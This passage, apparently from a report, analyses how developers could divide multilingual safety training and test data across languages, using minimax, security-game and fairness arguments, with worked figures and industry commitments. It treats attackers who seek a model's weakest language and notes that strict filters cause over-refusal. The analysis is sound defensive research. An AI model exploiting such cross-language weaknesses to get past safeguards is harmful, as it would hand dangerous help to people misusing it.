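Even if all three premises hold, the weakest language determines the attacker's chances only when no other defense could stop the attack. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, following 1983 work by Jack Hirshleifer, distinguishes three ways separate efforts can combine to protect a system. In the total-effort case, protection depends on the sum of the efforts. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the smallest, as when a city wall is only as good as its lowest point. In the best-shot case, it depends on the largest, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

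Ordinary failures resemble the total-effort case because every language adds to the total, while attacks resemble the weakest-link case because an attacker can choose the language where the model is least safe. As a second defence, a developer can translate each request and answer into English and run a classifier on the translation, so that one well-trained classifier covers every language. If the classifier stops 90 per cent of the unsafe answers that get past the model in a given language, a 9 per cent failure rate falls to 0.9 per cent without new training data in that language.

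*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses a similar choice between guarding individual sites and paying for border defence or intelligence, which protects all sites at once. A translating filter, however, will miss more in languages it translates poorly, and these may well be the languages in which the model had little safety training. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear whether failures outside English come from models, filters or both, and recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

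Attackers also have routes that don't depend on language. They may find the information in a library, use another company's model, or download a model whose refusals somebody has removed. Once one of these routes is easier than attacking the model in its weakest language, improving safety in that language further does little to reduce harm. The developer needs to make attacks in every language about as hard as the attacker's next-best option, which may take much less data than making every language as safe as possible.

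### Minimax allocation

A developer who accepts the argument in full would ignore the average and try to make the highest failure rate as low as possible. This is minimax allocation. With the learning curve used earlier, e_h = a_h / n_h^p, and no transfer or floor, the best plan makes the failure rate equal in every stratum. If one stratum were worse than the rest, the developer could lower the maximum by moving examples to it from a safer one. Writing t for the common failure rate gives

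a_h / n_h^p = t, and therefore n_h = (a_h / t)^(1/p)

Since t is the same everywhere, the sample sizes are proportional to a_h^(1/p):

n_h = n × a_h^(1/p) / Σ a_k^(1/p)

The population share W_h doesn't appear, so a language with a thousand users gets as many examples as one with a hundred million if the two are equally hard to make safe.

In the earlier training example, p is ½, and a_h is 1 for English and the other widely used languages but 2 for low-resource languages and the rare context. The values of a_h^(1/p) are therefore 1, 1, 4 and 4, so minimax divides 10,000 examples into 1,000, 1,000, 4,000 and 4,000. The failure rate is then 3.16 per cent in every stratum. The plan with the lowest average failure rate averaged 1.93 per cent, but its rate in the rare context was 9.2 per cent. Compared with that plan, minimax cuts the attacker's best chance by about two-thirds but raises the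 failure rate for English users from 1.5 to 3.2 per cent.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a similar contrast between defending against chance events and defending against terrorists. The best policy against chance concentrates money on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against a strategic opponent spreads it to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money in proportion. The researchers assumed that each unit of money has a constant effect at a given site, so their policy against chance concentrates money more than it would under a learning curve with diminishing returns.

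If answers differ in usefulness, a_h × u_h replaces a_h in the minimax rule, where u_h is the usefulness of an answer in stratum h compared with one in English. Halving the usefulness of answers in low-resource languages would cut those languages' share from 4,000 examples to 1,429. Ordinary users of those languages would then face a failure rate of 5.3 per cent, and a poor answer that doesn't help an attacker may still harm someone who trusts it.

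### Weighing attacks against ordinary failures

Most developers have to protect ordinary users and resist attackers with the same training set. Let m be the weight on attacks, between 0 and 1. The developer then wants to minimise

(1 − m) × Σ W_h e_h + m × (highest e_h)

The plan with the lowest average scores 1.93 + 7.24m percentage points, because its highest rate is 7.24 points above its average. Minimax scores 3.16 for every m. The two scores are equal when m is 1.23 / 7.24, so minimax is better when attacks have more than about 17 per cent of the weight.

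The weight depends on harm as well as on numbers. If a fraction s of conversations are attacks, and a successful attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary failure, then

m = sk / (1 − s + sk)

When the two kinds of failure do equal harm, attacks must make up 17 per cent of conversations before minimax is the better plan. That threshold falls to 2 per cent if a successful attack does ten times as much harm as the other kind of failure, and to 0.2 per cent if it does a hundred times as much. Few developers would expect 17 per cent of their traffic to come from attackers who seek out the weakest language, but 0.2 per cent is more plausible, at least for a widely available model. A hundredfold difference in harm is modest when one failure is a mildly harmful answer and the other is help with a weapon.

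If only half of the attackers look for the weakest stratum and the rest choose languages as ordinary users do, the required fraction of attackers roughly doubles when attacks are rare. Neither s nor k is easy to estimate, and k varies with the type of request. A developer could reasonably use a high m for data on weapons and a low one for data on rude replies.

A developer can also choose a plan between these two, and for moderate values of m such plans are much better than either. The table shows two of these intermediate plans.

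| Plan | English | Other widely used | Low-resource | Rare context | Average failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | 4,584 | 2,887 | 2,054 | 475 | 1.93% | 9.2% |
| Highest rate capped at 5% | 4,042 | 2,546 | 1,811 | 1,600 | 2.01% | 5.0% |
| Best for m = 10% | 3,807 | 2,398 | 1,897 | 1,897 | 2.04% | 4.6% |
| Minimax | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3.16% | 3.2% |

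The second plan suits a developer who thinks attackers have another route that works 5 per cent of the time. It nearly halves the highest failure rate and raises the average by less than a tenth of a point. Switching from it to minimax lowers the highest rate by less than 2 points and raises the average by more than a point. At m = 17 per cent, where the first and last plans both score about 3.2, the best plan in between scores 2.5. If every plan is available, full minimax is best only when attacks have at least 83 per cent of the weight.

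Minimax also protects less well against an attacker who tries the same request in every stratum. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 16 per cent under the plan with the lowest average and 12 per cent under minimax, a much smaller difference than between 9.2 and 3.2. This attacker's chance of success depends roughly on the sum of the failure rates. Minimising that sum gives n_h proportional to a_h^(1/(1+p)), or 1,932 examples in each of the first two strata and 3,068 in each of the others, and lowers the chance to 11 per cent. This rule also leaves out population shares, but it takes less data away from English than minimax does.

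### Defending before the attacker chooses

Developers train and release a model first, and attackers then look for its weaknesses. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other observes it before acting. Sinha and colleagues describe how security agencies have used such games to schedule road checkpoints at Los Angeles airport since 2007 and air marshals on American flights since 2009.

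In an example from their survey, a defender has two guards for four targets. The attacker gains 1, 2, 4 or 10 from a successful attack, depending on the target, and loses 1, 4, 4 or 5, respectively, if the target is guarded. The defender's best plan is to guard the targets with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The attacker's expected payoff is then zero for every target. For the last one, it is (1/3) × 10 − (2/3) × 5 = 0. Minimax training similarly equalises failure rates so that an attacker has no better chance of success in one stratum than in another.

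Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, call the targets that offer the attacker the highest expected payoff the attack set. Extra protection for a target outside this set doesn't reduce the attacker's payoff. For example, lowering a model's failure rate in English from 3 to 1 per cent does nothing against an attacker who can succeed 9 per cent of the time in Hausa. The comparison with physical security is limited because an airport can change its patrols at random every day, while a weakness in a trained model remains until the developer retrains the model or adds a filter, so attackers have time to find it.

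*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a defender who is unsure which targets the attacker values. In this model, strengthening one target makes an attack on the others more likely, and leaving a low-value target undefended can be the best choice. Bier criticised American rules that guaranteed every state 0.75 per cent of a security grant, because the money spent in Wyoming could protect more people if it were spent in New York.

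An attack on a small town in Wyoming does less damage than an attack on a large city, but instructions for a weapon do the same damage whichever language the attacker obtained them in. Bier's argument for leaving a target undefended therefore applies only where the model's answers are of little use to an attacker or where the harm stays within a small community.

Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, study a defender with one budget for both kinds of threat. A developer dealing with both ordinary failures and attacks has a similar problem. If the defender spends on both, the last dollar spent on each should bring the same benefit. The attacker in their model also chooses how hard to try. When a target is very valuable to the attacker, a small improvement in its defence can make the attacker try harder, while a large enough improvement makes the attacker give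 up. A developer who halves a failure rate may not halve the number of successful attacks, because some attackers will make more attempts.

In both models, the defender does at least as well by making the defences public as by keeping them secret, since visible defences can deter or redirect an attack. This doesn't mean that a developer should publish a list of its weakest languages, because Zhuang and Bier assume that the attacker already knows how well each level of defence works, whereas a real attacker may have to test many languages to find a weak one. Announcing that a filter covers every language is much closer to the openness that these models support.

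### Waiting to see where attackers go

A developer who doesn't know which language is weakest can also wait for attackers to find it, then repair it. Böhme and Moore modelled a defender facing 25 possible threats and an attacker who always uses the cheapest one still open. With moderate uncertainty about the attacker's costs, a defender with only one chance to invest should block 12 threats in advance, and attacks then succeed in 2.4 per cent of rounds. A defender who can add protection later should block only nine at first. Attacks then succeed in 6.1 per cent of rounds, but the return on security spending rises from 31 to 53 per cent because less money is spent on threats that never materialise.

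This supports holding back part of the training budget until after release. Doing so works for small, visible harms such as insulting replies, but not when one successful attack would be a disaster or when the developer can't tell that an attack has succeeded. A developer also can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Böhme and Moore counted only the defender's own losses, but much of the harm from a misused language model would fall on other people.

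### When minimax goes wrong

Minimax can waste almost the whole budget if one stratum has a high floor. In the earlier example, the rare context's failure rate was 18 per cent plus 0.2/√n_h, where n_h is its number of examples. The plan with the lowest average failure rate gives the rare context 106 examples. Its failure rate is then 19.9 per cent, and the average over all use is 2.0 per cent. Minimax gives the rare context 9,819 examples, English 30, the other widely used languages 30, and low-resource languages 121. The model then fails 18.2 per cent of the time in every stratum. Compared with the first plan, minimax lowers the highest failure rate by less than 2 percentage points and makes the model fail about 12 times as often for English users.

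The result follows from the objective, which counts only the worst stratum. An attacker who can succeed 18 per cent of the time in the rare context has no reason to go elsewhere, so training can hardly affect that attacker. The developer should deal with the floor in another way, such as a filter or a better base model, and use the training data where it helps. One way to allocate the data is to apply minimax only to e_h − F_h, the part of each failure rate that data can reduce. In the example, this gives the rare context 66 examples and leaves the other three strata at 2.5 per cent each. Those three will then be well protected if the developer later closes the gap in the rare context.

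A long list of languages causes a similar problem. Suppose that 60 languages replace the single low-resource stratum, each as hard to make safe as the stratum was, with no transfer between them. Minimax then gives English only 41 examples, and the model fails 15.7 per cent of the time in every stratum. The plan with the lowest average failure rate averages 3.9 per cent, with a highest rate of 22 per cent. Minimax becomes the better of the two when the weight on attacks reaches 66 per cent, up from 17 per cent. Minimax does much better with transfer. If an example in one of the 60 languages is worth a tenth of an example in each of the others, minimax can lower the failure rate in every stratum to 6.4 per cent.

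Minimax is also very sensitive to errors in the learning curves. With p = ½, a stratum with twice the a_h of another gets four times as many examples. With p = 0.1, close to the exponents for the larger safety datasets described earlier, it gets 1,024 times as many. The rule for the lowest average would give it less than twice as many if the two strata have equal shares. Small pilots can't measure a_h and p accurately enough for minimax, as the book-review experiment by Rolf and colleagues showed. A cap on the highest failure rate is safer than full minimax because the developer can add data to the weakest strata in stages, test after each stage, and stop when a stratum reaches the cap or no longer improves.

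## Severity, fairness and minimum coverage for small language communities

Attackers can switch to whichever language works best, so developers have a reason to disregard population shares when defending against misuse. Ordinary users write in the languages they know, so the number of people a failure affects matters for them. But a developer who weights languages by use has to decide what counts as use, how much worse some failures are than others, and whether a small community deserves more protection than its size alone would give it.

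### Counting users, messages or tokens

A language's share of use depends on whether it is measured in users, messages or tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes). In a made-up service, 90 people write in English and 10 in Amharic. Each English user sends 20 messages a week and each Amharic user sends 8. A typical message takes 50 tokens in English and 200 in Amharic, because the model breaks Amharic into very small pieces. Amharic then has 10 per cent of the users, 4 per cent of the messages and 15 per cent of the tokens.

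Messages are the natural unit for predicting how many failures will happen, since every reply can fail, while tokens mostly measure how much computing is used. Users are a better unit for a developer who wants to protect people equally, because someone who writes all day has no greater claim to safe answers than someone who writes once a month.

Users are also hard to count by language because many people write in more than one. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey of chatbot users in Italy, 95 per cent used Italian and 52 per cent used English, partly because English seemed more reliable to them. English use was more common among graduates (56.5 per cent) than among others (38.2 per cent). A count that assigns each person one language doesn't show who switches between languages or who can't, and those who can't may depend most on the model being safe in their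 own language.

### The languages people use with chatbots

The most recent large count, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), found that by June 2026 more than half of active users on individual plans wrote mainly in a language other than English. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic were the most common languages among these users. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown fastest in share since July 2023.

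Public collections of conversations contain much more English than other languages. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered conversations that people shared from five chatbots. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a research website. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used the Australian part of WildChat, another public collection.

| Source | What it counts | English | Other languages |
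|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Active adult ChatGPT users, by main language | Under 50% | Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the largest |
| *ShareChat* | 142,808 shared conversations | 61.8% | Japanese 18.0%, each other language under 3% |
| *Whose Facts Count?* | 600 conversations | 76.3% | Chinese 1.8%; Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian one conversation each |
| *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* | 37,845 conversations | 60.7% | Persian 11.3%, Chinese 5.7%, Yoruba 3.1% |

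People who share their chats or visit a research website are not typical users, so a developer shouldn't take W_h from these collections. The Australian figures for Persian and Yoruba look too high for the country's population, and a few heavy users or mistakes in language detection could explain them. The data still show that a user's country is a poor substitute for the user's language.

The choice of source can change an allocation considerably. *Whose Facts Count?* cites estimates that Arabic speakers make up about 5.2 per cent of internet users. On the research site, one conversation in 600 was in Arabic, so Arabic's share of traffic there was probably below 0.8 per cent. Under the earlier training rule with p = ½, using the internet share instead of the site's share would increase the number of Arabic examples at least 3.5 times relative to a language whose share is the same in both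 sources.

### Low use can result from poor service

A language's share of use partly reflects how well models already handle it. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares AI use in 147 countries and economies. In countries where a low-resource language dominates, 9.9 per cent of working-age people used AI in 2025, against 21.3 per cent elsewhere. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age removed most of that gap. The remaining 2.1 percentage points imply that AI use in these countries would be about 21 per cent higher without the language barrier, with a 95 per cent range from 4 to 38.

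That evidence is only suggestive. Two of the four estimation methods gave ranges that just included zero. The researchers also assigned each country a single dominant language, and their list puts Benin and the Democratic Republic of Congo in the high-resource group, presumably because French is the official language. In the invented example, a 21 per cent rise in use would increase the low-resource share only from 9 to 10.7 per cent.

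The correction could be much larger for people who already use AI but write in English because it works badly in their own language. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 Microsoft Copilot conversations from 2024, drawn from up to 250 regular users per country. In Asia and Africa, more users wrote mainly in English than estimates of the number of English speakers would suggest, while in Europe and the Americas fewer generally did.

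Daepp and Slaughter also compared each language's use with the average score of 15 models on a knowledge test in that language. Most languages with scores below about 65, including Arabic, had less than a hundredth of the use of English. Above 65, use rose with the score. African languages averaged 41 and were almost absent from the conversations. The study can't show that poor performance caused the low use, since the languages that models handle well also tend to be spoken in richer countries. Models have also improved since 2024.

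If poor service does drive people away, weighting by past use can make a small language's position worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues gave a formal model of this in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). A developer repeatedly trains a model on data from its current users. The expected number of users in group h then changes as follows:

λ_h(next round) = λ_h × ν(e_h) + b_h

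Here λ_h is the current number of users in group h, ν(e_h) is the fraction who stay when the group's error rate is e_h, and b_h is the number of newcomers. A small group supplies little data, gets a less accurate model, loses users and supplies even less data next time. The researchers showed that training for the lowest average error can make a model unfair even if it starts out fair.

The allocation rules in the earlier sections can produce the same loop. Suppose two languages are equally hard to make safe, failures follow the square-root learning curve, and people leave at a rate proportional to the failure rate. A quarter of all newcomers write in the smaller language. If the developer allocates examples in proportion to current users, the smaller language ends up with 10 per cent of users. It then gets 100 of every 1,000 examples and fails three times as often as the larger language.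 Its users leave at three times the rate, so its share stays at 10 per cent. The developer could easily mistake that figure for natural demand. Under the rule that minimises the average failure rate, the share settles at 16 per cent. Under equal failure rates, it settles at 25 per cent, the same as among newcomers.

The loop probably works more through poor answers and over-refusal than through unsafe answers, because many users never see an unsafe answer or don't recognise one. A developer can weaken the loop by basing W_h partly on how many people could use the model in each language. This may divert money from current users, but safety data takes time to collect, and a developer who waits for new users to arrive will give the first of them an untested model.

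### Weighting failures by severity

The rules so far treat all ordinary failures as equally bad, but some are worse than others. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) cites an example from a Gates Foundation report, in which a model might translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her water has broken as "thrown away water". The same kind of mistake would hardly matter in a restaurant review.

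Let v_h be the average harm of a failure in stratum h, with an ordinary failure counting as 1. The developer now wants to minimise Σ W_h v_h e_h, and the training rule becomes

n_h proportional to (W_h v_h a_h)^(1/(1+p))

Giving more weight to failures that affect one vulnerable group can raise the failure rate for another. In the earlier training example, the plan with the lowest average failure rate gave the rare context 475 of 10,000 examples. If a failure there does ten times as much harm as one elsewhere, the plan that minimises total harm gives it 1,879. The context's failure rate then falls from 9.2 to 4.6 per cent, and total harm falls by 11 per cent. The extra examples come from every other stratum, including low-resource languages, where the failure rate rises from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent.

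Severity has a stronger effect on testing. To estimate total harm most precisely, a developer should make n_h proportional to W_h v_h S_h, so the severity weight isn't reduced by an exponent. The rare context would then get 2,371 of the 10,000 test prompts, instead of the 301 it would get under ordinary Neyman allocation.

Nobody can measure the severity weight v_h precisely, because it depends on a judgement about how bad different harms are. The training rule partly dampens errors in this weight. With p = ½, a weight that is twice too high gives a stratum about 1.6 times as many examples as it should, relative to the others. The weight may also vary between places for the same kind of request. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on biological materials, where an answer that seems low-risk elsewhere could be a real help to an attacker.

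### Least total harm

People who agree on severity weights can still disagree about how to share out the remaining harm. The table applies several positions to the earlier training example. Failure rates are in brackets, and every failure has a severity of 1.

| Position | English | Other widely used | Low-resource | Rare context | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | 4,584 (1.5%) | 2,887 (1.9%) | 2,054 (4.4%) | 475 (9.2%) | 1.93% |
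| Coverage floor of 1,000, rest by total harm | 4,331 (1.5%) | 2,728 (1.9%) | 1,941 (4.5%) | 1,000 (6.3%) | 1.96% |
| Priority to the worst off | 3,650 (1.7%) | 2,581 (2.0%) | 2,827 (3.8%) | 942 (6.5%) | 1.99% |
| Equal protection | 1,000 (3.2%) | 1,000 (3.2%) | 4,000 (3.2%) | 4,000 (3.2%) | 3.16% |

The argument for minimizing total harm assumes that two equally bad failures matter equally, whoever suffers them. A developer with a fixed budget should then put each example where it prevents the most harm. Switching from this plan to equal protection would prevent about 1,700 failures per million conversations in the two smaller strata but cause about 14,000 more in the two larger ones. Supporters of minimizing total harm can fairly ask what justifies a net increase of about 12,000 failures.

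Critics reply that this sum weighs the total of small changes for many people against large changes for a few. Equal protection raises the risk in an English conversation by 1.7 percentage points and lowers the risk in the rare context by 6 points. They also point out that the rule can leave a very small group with very few examples. A language that accounts for 0.001 per cent of use, and is as hard to make safe as the low-resource stratum, would get about five examples, though it could have 10,000 speakers in a service with a billion users.

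The first position depends heavily on W_h being a fair measure of who matters. If W_h is low because of earlier neglect, minimising total harm makes the result of that neglect a reason to continue it.

### Equal protection

Another view is that each user has a claim to the same protection, regardless of how many people speak their language. People don't choose their first language, and they can't see a model's failure rate before relying on it. A company that offers its product in Swahili invites Swahili speakers to use it on the same terms as everyone else.

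The main drawback, as the table shows, is that the failure rate for English users more than doubles. A developer could also equalize the rates without helping anyone, by leaving the small strata as they are and letting English get worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this problem the levelling-down objection in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). If equality matters in itself, then achieving it by making some people worse off and nobody better off is an improvement in at least one respect, which many people find hard to accept.

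Developers are most likely to level down by refusing more requests everywhere. A model that refuses everything is equally safe in every language, but milder versions of this approach are harder to spot. Suppose a model gives 44 unsafe answers in 1,000 conversations in a low-resource language, and the developer adds a strict filter that cuts them to 15, the English figure. If 950 of the conversations are harmless and the filter blocks a fifth of those, it prevents 29 unsafe answers but refuses 190 reasonable requests. The unsafe rates are now equal, but the product is much worse in the low-resource language. Some of its users will leave or switch to English, and the language's share of usage will fall.

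This objection rules out equal unsafe rates across languages as the only goal. It is much weaker against a developer who also compares over-refusal and the usefulness of answers across languages, and who counts only improvements in the worse-served languages as progress. The comparison has to cover every language because over-refusal can rise in one and not in another.

### Priority to the worst off

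Parfit contrasted equality with the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. Levelling down has no appeal on this view, because it benefits nobody. One way to express the idea is to minimise Σ W_h e_h^ρ, where ρ is at least 1. A higher ρ gives more weight to strata with high failure rates. The best allocation is

n_h proportional to (W_h a_h^ρ)^(1/(1+pρ))

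With ρ = 1, this rule minimises total harm. As ρ grows without limit, it becomes minimax allocation, which equalises the failure rates here. With ρ = 2 and p = ½, it simplifies to a_h √W_h, so for equally difficult strata it matches the square-root form of power allocation. The table's priority row uses this version, which lowers the failure rate to 3.8 per cent in low-resource languages and 6.5 per cent in the rare context, and raises the average by only 0.06 points.

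Parfit's view concerns how well people's lives go, and the stratum with the highest failure rate may not contain the people who are worst off. A prosperous speaker of a small European language may face a higher failure rate than a poor Spanish speaker with no doctor nearby, and the formula would favour the first. A developer could partly account for this by raising v_h where users have few other sources of help, but would need information about users that it may not have and perhaps shouldn't collect. The choice of ρ is also a moral judgement that data can't settle, though values between 1 and 2 have only a small downside in this example.

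### A coverage floor

A coverage floor gives every stratum a minimum amount of data or testing and divides the rest by expected harm. Its supporters accept that the number of people affected matters once everyone has some basic protection. One argument for a floor doesn't depend on fairness. A developer can't estimate the expected harm in a language that nobody has tested, so some testing has to come before any weighting by harm.

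The floor of 1,000 training examples in the table lowers the rare context's failure rate from 9.2 to 6.3 per cent. It raises the average by only 0.03 points because just one stratum falls below the floor. If 60 languages replace the low-resource stratum, even a floor of 150 examples for each would take 9,000 of the 10,000 examples. A training floor is therefore practical only with a larger budget or strong transfer between languages, and with strong transfer many languages may not need their own examples.

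A minimum amount of test data for each language is easier to justify than a minimum amount of training data, because even if safety training transfers between languages, the result still needs checking. The size of the minimum should depend on the failure rate it has to detect. Testing 59 harmful prompts per language would usually reveal a 5 per cent attack success rate. Adding 59 harmless prompts per language to test for over-refusal brings the total to 7,080 prompts for 60 languages. A minimum of ten prompts per language would look inclusive but could miss a failure rate of 20 per cent.

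Testing a model to a given precision takes as many prompts in a language with 5,000 speakers as in one with 50 million. One might still object to giving both languages the same minimum coverage, because claims to protection belong to people, not languages. Bier similarly criticized guaranteed security grants for Wyoming. A developer can reasonably accept less precision for the smaller language, but a test with too few prompts is uninformative.

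### Thousands of languages

There are roughly 7,000 languages, and applying the same testing minimum to all of them would take 826,000 prompts. For many, the developer would struggle to find even one qualified translator. No plausible budget would cover this, so there can't be a right to equal coverage in every language if that means separate data for each.

The objection does not rule out a weaker obligation, which could apply to languages that the developer advertises or in which the model already writes well enough for people to rely on it. If the model can barely write a language, it can tell the user so and offer another, but this does not help people who speak only that language. Filters that translate requests give some protection in languages with no training data.

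The developer can also follow survey practice and sample the languages themselves. It would group the remaining languages by family, script or region, then draw some at random for each new model. If a tenth of them have a serious problem, a random draw of 29 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected language. Testing all 29 at the floor above would take 3,422 prompts. Every language would have some chance of selection, and the developer would learn how common problems are among languages it can't cover individually, though not the failure rate in any language left out.

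### Tiers and benchmarks in use

The Frontier Model Forum recommends three tiers of language coverage for tests about weapons and cyberattacks. The first is full testing capability in high-priority languages, which developers would choose by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources. The second is basic capability in additional languages, and the third is a minimum safety floor and targeted research for low-resource languages.

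This is close to setting a coverage floor and allocating the rest by risk, but the Forum doesn't say how many languages or prompts belong in each tier. With 10,000 prompts, a developer might give 500 to each of 10 languages, 100 to each of 30, and 20 to each of 100. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points in the first tier and 3 in the second. In the third, 20 prompts would reliably produce at least one failure only if the failure rate were about 14 per cent or more. The selection criteria can also conflict. Choosing languages by available resources favours those that already have test data and tends to preserve the existing imbalance.

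Most multilingual safety benchmarks span 10 to 20 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of harm in English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned. Neither the current nor the planned languages include an African language. They also omit Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, the largest languages on ChatGPT after English. Anthropic's seven languages for single-message tests of Claude Mythos Preview included Arabic but not Spanish or Portuguese. Other test sets, including RefusEU, cover both, but current coverage doesn't follow frequency of use, let alone need.

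*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Research survey that found many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one evaluation benchmark. The paper adds that a health test translated from English may include little about tuberculosis, which is common in India.

### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026, leading AI companies made two voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at a summit in India. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket as participants.

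The companies' first promise was that by the next summit, due in Geneva in 2027, they would publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI. Their second was to strengthen testing across under-represented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) reports in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The promises complement each other because a developer needs to know who uses a model in which language before it can weight the tests. But the Indian government presented the usage data mainly as evidence about jobs, skills and productivity, so companies could keep the first promise without publishing each language's share of use.

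The commitments are also hard to enforce. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7. Bhatia and colleagues call the second commitment a massive step forward but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results and let independent researchers run tests.

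There has been some progress since. OpenAI's June figures on users' languages are the kind of information the first promise should produce. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, set a joint five-year goal to enable an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to use AI in their own language and voice (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). Meta and Cohere, which joined the New Delhi commitments, are not signatories.

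The signatories plan to build open language data, benchmarks and working tools, and to reach people safely. In their joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, they propose to "set benchmarks, and ensure model-makers use them". Pollard reports that a secretariat will track each organisation's promises, but the governance is still unsettled. One member, the Coalition on Digital Impact, has proposed a "Minimum Viable Dataset", which sets out what a language needs to be included in AI, and has called on the developers to test their systems in low-resource languages (CODI, 2026).

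Better access could raise the number of failures if safety work doesn't keep up. In the invented example, suppose low-resource languages grow from 9 to 20 per cent of use, the other strata shrink in proportion, and the model stays the same. The overall failure rate rises from 2.3 to 3.2 per cent. Developers who join the access effort therefore need to fund safety data for these languages in advance, based on their expected rather than current share of use.

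### Facebook's division of moderation work

Social media companies faced the same choice earlier, and leaked documents show how Facebook made it. In October 2021, Sheera Frenkel and Davey Alba reported in the *New York Times* that 87 per cent of the company's budget for time spent classifying misinformation was earmarked for the United States and 13 per cent for the rest of the world, although North Americans made up only about 10 per cent of daily users. If all those North Americans are counted as American, Facebook budgeted roughly 60 times as much per user in the United States as elsewhere.

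That division is far from proportional, and severity can't easily justify it, since misinformation has contributed to violence in several countries outside the United States. A Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the figures left out the company's outside fact-checking partners, most of whom worked in other countries. Counting them would narrow the gap, but even if they had doubled the effort outside the United States, the difference per user would still have been about thirtyfold.
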